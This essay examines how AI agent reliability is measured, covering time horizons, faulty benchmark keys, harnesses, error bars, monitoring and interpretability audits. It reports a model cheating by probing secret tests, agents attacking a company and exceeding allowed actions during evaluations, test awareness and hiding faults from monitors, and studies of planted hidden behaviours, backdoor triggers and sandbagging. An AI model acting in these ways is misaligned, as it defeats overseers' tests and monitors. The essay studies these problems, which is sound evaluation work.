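Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to do more than make agents more capable, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

The tracker's results support the objection more than this reply suggests. The six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate, and the least accurate agent is the least reliable. From the least reliable agent to the most reliable, the failure rate falls from 83% to 25%, and the gap to a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability is improving, though more slowly than accuracy. Some of this correlation comes from the metrics themselves, since an overconfident agent gets a better Brier score just by succeeding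 more often.

In the essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. They doubt that reliability will keep rising in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the way it fails stops mattering. At 1,000 tasks a day, an agent with 99.9% accuracy would still fail about once a day.

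### Success half the time

The best-known measure of what agents can do uses a much lower bar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time that human experts typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes these figures. It has skilled people complete most of its tasks to see how long they take, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that can be written as

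p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, a model from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With k = 1, a value assumed here for simple arithmetic, the same curve gives these lengths for higher bars:

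| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 34 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4 minutes |

With a flatter curve (k = 0.6), the 80% horizon would be about 14 minutes. METR fits the steepness for each model and charts horizons at 50% and 80%, but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

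METR expects time horizons at stricter success thresholds to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, which have grown at similar rates. If horizons doubled every four months, successors to the agent in the table would reach 80% success on 137-minute tasks in eight months and 99% in a little over two years. On that assumption, greater capability does bring reliability, but after a long delay.

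The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly software tasks that can be scored automatically, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that one task was to design a new AI evaluation and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The title of METR's own post, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

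In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in that work than benchmarks suggest. He adds that the length of tasks agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and the companies chose what to release, but the results point in the same direction as METR's finding about messy tasks.

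### Wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, using automatic tests to check each fix. In 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138. For 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected fixes that worked.

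The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody can pass those 82 and all the others are sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to review problems that a model had trouble with.

OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that one too, and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If models can't pass any of the broken tasks, a model that solves 90% of the sound ones scores 63%, and a model that solves 95% scores 66.5%. The second model fails half as many sound tasks, but its score is only 3.5 points higher.

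Faulty answer keys also distort other measures. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration looked better on those 26 tasks, because an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. The problem is worse for rare failures. If 1% of the keys are wrong, nobody can use the raw score to confirm an error rate of 0.1%, however many tasks there are.

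### The software around the model

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task step by step. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and adjusts the harness to remove failures that have little to do with the model's ability. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark, and warn that a different one could produce quite different results for an agent's reliability.

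A fair comparison of two models requires the same harness for both, but a harness chosen to suit one model may show more about how much that model can do. Either way, the result describes the model and harness together, so a company that changes the harness has to test again.

A fault in the harness can also look like a weakness in the model. Princeton's agents failed every GAIA task that involved an Excel spreadsheet until the team noticed a missing software component.

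### Cheating and leaked answers

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another task it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

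| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the most relevant of the three for a user who needs the work done as instructed.

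METR also says that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. It says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Benchmark answers can also leak to the agents being tested. The Princeton team found that its harness stored the correct GAIA answers in a folder the agents could open, and that in many cases agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before publishing its final results.

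Contamination, where test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, is harder to fix. OpenAI reports that contamination affected SWE-bench Verified. A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark and can solve 60% of the rest would score 68%, although its accuracy on new questions would be 60%.

Testing models on newer problems is one way to check for contamination, where test problems appear in the training data. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models solved about 77% of SWE-bench in early 2026, compared with 36% on a version with continually updated problems. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but the newer problems may also be harder.

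### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. For users, this is a distribution shift in which the relevant feature is whatever reveals the test. That clue can be trivial. The file paths that the Princeton team gave to agents contained the benchmark's name until the team noticed. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that awareness of being evaluated limits its alignment tests.

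After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond what it is allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that had learned to recognise such tests could produce the same result.

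Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a safe model always passes. If the test exposes 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If dangerous models usually recognise the test, so the test exposes only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. Repeating the test does not help if the model recognises it every time.

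A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because a model has little reason to fake misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer such problems, because they might have learned to hide them. That reasoning is sensible, but it makes progress hard to demonstrate, since a drop in observed problems could mean that a model is safer or that its faults are better hidden.

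### Error bars

Even with sound tasks and honest answers, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of 26 tasks, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from one that succeeds on 70%.

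The formula assumes independent questions, but benchmarks often contain clusters, such as five questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. If each cluster has m questions and their results have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 500 questions on 100 passages and a correlation of 0.5, a score of 80% has a margin of 6.1 points instead of 3.5.

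Repeated runs of one task form a cluster too. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose there are 30 such tasks with six runs each, and the mixed ones succeed half the time. Treating the 180 runs as independent gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 15. Even unlimited reruns would barely reduce it, so the evaluator needs more tasks to narrow it.

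Raj and colleagues deal with this by averaging over the variants of each task, then measuring how much the averages differ between tasks. They also propose a statistical test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent. This test is less useful, because a single inconsistent result is enough to show that the agent is not perfectly consistent.

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a narrower margin of error. Suppose that on 500 unrelated questions, only model A is right on 40, only model B is right on 20, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. A leads by 4 points, with a margin of error of 3 points. If A scored 84% and B scored 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the margin would be almost 5 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

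None of these margins accounts for wrong answer keys, leaks or how cheating is treated. Under METR's usual rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both other estimates.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can observe it on real inputs, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Monitoring can also reveal changes over time, such as a concept shift or the effects of a new harness. According to METR, OpenAI discovered several of Sol's incidents by monitoring internal use. Outside reports help too, as when school districts documented the buses that Waymo's taxis had passed.

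But monitoring cannot prevent the first failures, and a single error can be as serious as deleting a database. Staff may also need time to notice a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a week and its accuracy drops from 95% to 90%. If staff check 100 random cases a week, they expect to find ten errors instead of five. One such week could be bad luck, so they might wait for a second, and by then the model has made about 1,000 extra errors.

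Alarm counts can also mislead, because they depend on both how often a model misbehaves and how easily the monitor detects it. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 real incidents with one model and 40 incidents with the next. The second model may have caused 50 incidents, of which the monitor again caught 80%, or 100 that were harder to spot. Someone has to review a random sample of unflagged cases, or plant known incidents and count how many the monitor catches, to find out which happened.

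Reviewing unflagged cases works only if the reviewer can recognise an error. A reviewer can easily catch a wrong refund by checking the booking, but subtly bad legal advice may go unnoticed for years. METR adds that outsiders cannot use ordinary tests before release to establish whether models are learning to evade a monitor, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's systems.

### What each method estimates

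| Method | What it estimates | Condition under which the estimate holds |
|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark run | Average success on similar tasks | Sound answer keys, no leaks, same harness in use |
| Repeated runs | How much results vary on the same task | Same model version and settings in use |
| Rewordings and injected faults | Loss of accuracy under those changes | Changes in use resemble the tested ones |
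| Confidence compared with results | Whether users can spot likely failures | Similar mix of tasks in use |
| Time horizon | Task length at a chosen success rate | Tasks resemble real work, and cheating is rare |
| Staged tests of conduct | How often a model oversteps its limits | The model behaves as it would outside a test |
| Estimates without labels | Accuracy in a new setting | The method's assumption about the shift is true |
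| Long series of tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Independent tests that match the inputs in use |
| Random audits after release | Current error rate in use | Reviewers can recognise errors |

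## Whether looking inside a model finds faults that testing misses

The methods in the table above all depend on inputs that somebody has tried or users have sent, so they miss any fault that those inputs don't trigger. Researchers who study how models work hope to find these faults earlier by examining the numbers inside the network.

### Three kinds of tool

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on one output. The simplest method scores pixel xᵢ by the gradient ∂z/∂xᵢ, where z is the logit for the model's answer. The gradient is how fast z rises as the pixel gets brighter. For z = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the scores are 3 and 0.1. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image. The map shows where the output is sensitive to the image, but not which feature there affects it. On a chest X-ray, a bright patch over the lungs could reflect pneumonia or a wire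 lying on the patient's chest.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations h as its input and often has the form

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

To build a probe for false statements, an engineer runs the model on statements already known to be true or false, records the activations, and fits the probe's parameters w and b without changing the model. For a new statement, the probe's output q estimates the probability that it is false. If the probe works, the activations contain information about whether a statement is false, though the model may not use that information when it answers.

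A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a list of feature strengths rather than a logit. Training keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h while leaving most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to ĥ. Training does not give the features meanings, so researchers or a language model label each one, for example as "criticism of government", based on the texts that activate it.

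### Shortcuts that nobody has named

A heat map is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained image models to rely on shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children in the youngest age group, then trained a network to estimate age groups. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

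The team compared heat maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When an X-ray carried the tag, the faulty hand model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so someone who already suspects the tag can confirm it. But the sound model ignored the tag, and its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so an engineer might reject a good model. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

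An engineer who has not thought of the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those X-rays, maps from the faulty and sound models scored 0.35 to 0.39 against each other for three of the four methods. The maps differed, but an engineer normally has no sound model for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot conclusively detect an unknown cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some methods and proposes a common measure for comparing them.

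Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Concept scores measure how much the model's answer depends on something the user names, such as stripes.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, after a warning about such cues |
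|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores made people who had no warning slightly more doubtful of the faulty model, but only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it. This is consistent with the case of the COVID-19 detectors, where DeGrave's team noticed the mismatched data sources before they used heat maps.

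Doctors have even less to go on, because they see one patient at a time. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised study with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure, and were right 73.0% of the time on their own. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

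| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, so this is not good evidence that explanations protect users, though a useful benefit remains possible. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a smaller study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

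### Searching for planted behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic held a blind audit in which four teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective. The model's trainers had taught it to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of a team's access from the skill of its members. The same people also can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

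Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to audit models for hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which had a second model write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No tool that used the model's internals did as well.

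The effect of the internal tools depended on how the team had trained the target model. The tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training not to confess. They lowered it by three to four points on models that had received the stricter kind. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training. On these, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

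In one case, inspection helped an agent find a model's bias against AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed the bias in only one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features about AI governance, asked the model about policy, and found the bias in eight attempts. Two tools that only prompted the model found it in 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features about the input format of programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

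In the planted behaviour most like a fault under distribution shift, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing wrong. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped. The agent succeeded when it had the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, because the model invented users from Anthropic. This worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the milder training.

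These results may underrate inspection, since a more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. That audit shows a limit of testing, but not that inspection would have succeeded.

### What the internals add to a prediction

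An auditor with internal tools may do better only because the tools help it ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by giving every auditor the same questions and answers. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as answering "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. Each input had ten fields, and the rule used one to four of them. The auditor, a pair of language models, saw ten of a trained model's decisions and predicted its decisions on 90 other inputs.

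Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, and asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Others had learned to give no explanation or a false one. For these models, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, with the largest gains coming from a refined version called relevance patching. Sparse autoencoders and tools that trace a model's circuits gave no reliable benefit, probably because they mostly reflected which field was present and what value it had, while gradients reflected which fields decided the answer.

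Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. For the best possible auditor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information, in nats, that W provides about Y beyond everything else the auditor has. If the tool repeats what the model has already said, I is zero and so is the gain. The bound is loose, though, since 0.005 nats would already allow a gain of five points.

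Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow extra training used to plant a fault can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

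The team gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit of this kind, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent predicted no better with sparse autoencoders or two tools that describe activations in words than it did from the conversation alone. Results were similar with two other predictor models, and after an overnight attempt to optimise the tools' settings. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

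The agent could read activations but not change them, so the study did not test methods that switch off parts of a model. The study also suggests a practical case for testing, since a full investigation by editing prompts cost about $1 to $2. Once a fault has shown up in ordinary answers, finding its cause without looking inside the model can be cheap. The team had more success training models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the improvement carried over to prompts from a new source. Neither method helps find a fault that has not yet appeared.

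### Whether the tools survive a shift

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a change in the data can break it, as with any other classifier. Suppose an engineer trains a probe to detect false statements using short factual sentences, and most of the false ones happen to contain the word "not". The probe may learn to recognise negation instead, and then flag true sentences containing "not" as false when it is in use. A probe for harmful requests may also fail because people reword their requests to avoid it.

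Shakhovska and colleagues measured such a decline on a different task, predicting which Telegram messages would be widely forwarded. They trained probes on the averaged activations of three multilingual language models. The probes' conformal coverage, which had a target of 90%, fell from 92–93% in January to 85–86% by May. Using a large model's internal features did not protect the probes from the change in the news.

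Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety researchers published negative results for them and said they were giving this research lower priority. According to Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, the autoencoders performed worse on shifted tasks than "dense" baselines, which are not limited to a sparse set of features. They propose a geometric reason why the autoencoders' explanations become less faithful to what the model computes.

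An autoencoder's dictionary covers the directions in which activations vary on its training text. On new text, those directions can turn. Suppose all the activations lie along one line in training and along a line 30 degrees away in use. Projecting the new activations onto the old line keeps cos² 30°, or 75%, of their squared length and loses the other 25%. With many directions, Lim and colleagues define the gap as

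Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖_F

where each Π is the projection onto the main directions and ‖ ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They prove that the avoidable part of the projection loss grows with the square of this gap.

Their remedy turns the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it. On prompts designed to induce hallucinations, they replaced the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This changed the model's prediction loss by 0.041 with the old dictionary and by only 0.0017 with the adjusted one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the change fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. These comparisons show that an old dictionary can be improved for new text, but they don't measure how much faithfulness it had lost.

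Turning the dictionary was not enough. In one test with a related tool, it reduced the gap to zero, but the features that the tool ranked highest then had less effect on the model's output than before. Refitting corrected this, but it needs about 2,000 activations from the new text. Engineers can get these only once examples of the new conditions exist, so refitting cannot help them foresee a failure under conditions that nobody has sampled.

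Simple models that imitate an opaque one can mislead in another way. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict house prices in Californian areas with middling incomes, then fitted a linear model to imitate the network. Agreement below is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the imitation reproduced:

| Areas | Agreement | Network's error | Imitation's error |
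|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In the richest areas, the imitation agreed with the network as closely as before, although the network's error had nearly doubled. In the poorest areas, agreement fell sharply while the network's error hardly changed. Checking agreement alone would therefore have flagged the poorest areas and missed the richest.

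Li (2026) proves in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that if a simplified explanation of a model is systematically wrong on some group of inputs, some shift in the inputs will expose the fault. Suppose predictions based on the explanation have an average loss δ higher than the model's on that group, while the two average losses differ by at most ε on the old data. If a share λ of new inputs comes from the group and the rest from the old mix, the explanation's average loss is at least λδ − ε higher than the model's. With δ = 0.8, ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, and loss measured as the error rate, that is at least six extra errors per 100 inputs on average. The result concerns a shift chosen to expose the fault, so it does not show how often ordinary shifts do so.

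Li also found that several accurate models of simulated credit scores received different attributions. Li blames underspecification, the problem D'Amour's team described, because limited data cannot show which attributions reflect the true pattern.

Explanations also don't necessarily change when a model starts to fail. In another of Shakhovska's experiments on Telegram messages, a readable linear model's coverage fell from 93% to 82% between January and May, but the measure of drift in its explanations barely changed over those months. It responded mainly to a shortage of training data.

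### How to settle the question

The best argument for inspection is that some faults cannot appear in ordinary test results. Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that if two models differ only in their response to a feature that is always zero in the test data, no statistic computed from their predictions on that data can distinguish them. In a more realistic experiment, the team planted a trigger phrase in some of the training examples for a small language model. The model's coverage on clean data stayed at 88–90%, but adding the phrase to a message during use changed its answer up to 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model without the planted trigger.

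The theorem does not cover tests on inputs chosen to differ from ordinary data. A tester who thinks of the feature can set it to one and see what happens. Inspection would still be valuable if it revealed the feature to someone who had not thought of it. In the team's example it does, because the gradient with respect to the hidden feature is large even when the feature is zero. But a small change to the example defeats this check. Let v be the hidden feature, and suppose it adds

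W × max(0, v − 0.5)

to the model's score. When v is zero, both this term and its gradient are zero, so a heat map computed on the test data shows nothing either. The fault is still in the weights, but an auditor has to know where to look. Judging whether a model relies on the wrong features also takes a reference for what it *should* rely on, which somebody has to supply.

The case for testing is that, so far, prompting tools have found more planted behaviours than internal tools have, editing prompts has explained natural ones with little effort, and heat maps have raised false alarms. But gradients helped somewhat when models gave false explanations or none, and most of these experiments looked for behaviour that an auditor could bring out with the right prompt. It is therefore unclear how well inspection would find a fault that appears only in conditions the auditor has not imagined.

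An experiment could compare the two approaches on that kind of fault:

1. Researchers train several hundred pairs of models with equal scores on ordinary tests. One model in each pair fails after a particular shift. They plant some of the faults and let others arise naturally, for example by retraining with different random seeds.
2. They assign each model at random to auditors who may only test it or to auditors who may also inspect it. Both groups have the same total budget for staff and computing, so time spent on inspection leaves less for testing.
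3. The auditors do not know what the shift will be. They state the probability that the model will fail, and describe the inputs on which they expect it to.
4. Somebody else applies the shift and scores both answers, including the false alarms on sound models.

Current benchmarks only partly match the budgets of the auditors they compare. Zhong and colleagues gave all auditors the same ten decisions, but provided the internal tools in addition to these. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much text the agent could write, but did not count the output of its tools.

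The experiment would need nearly 400 faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Zhong and colleagues trained 720, so this is feasible for small models. Researchers should report the results for planted and natural faults separately, because a tool that detects the traces of narrow extra training could do well on the planted faults and still miss a shortcut that the model learned from its original data.
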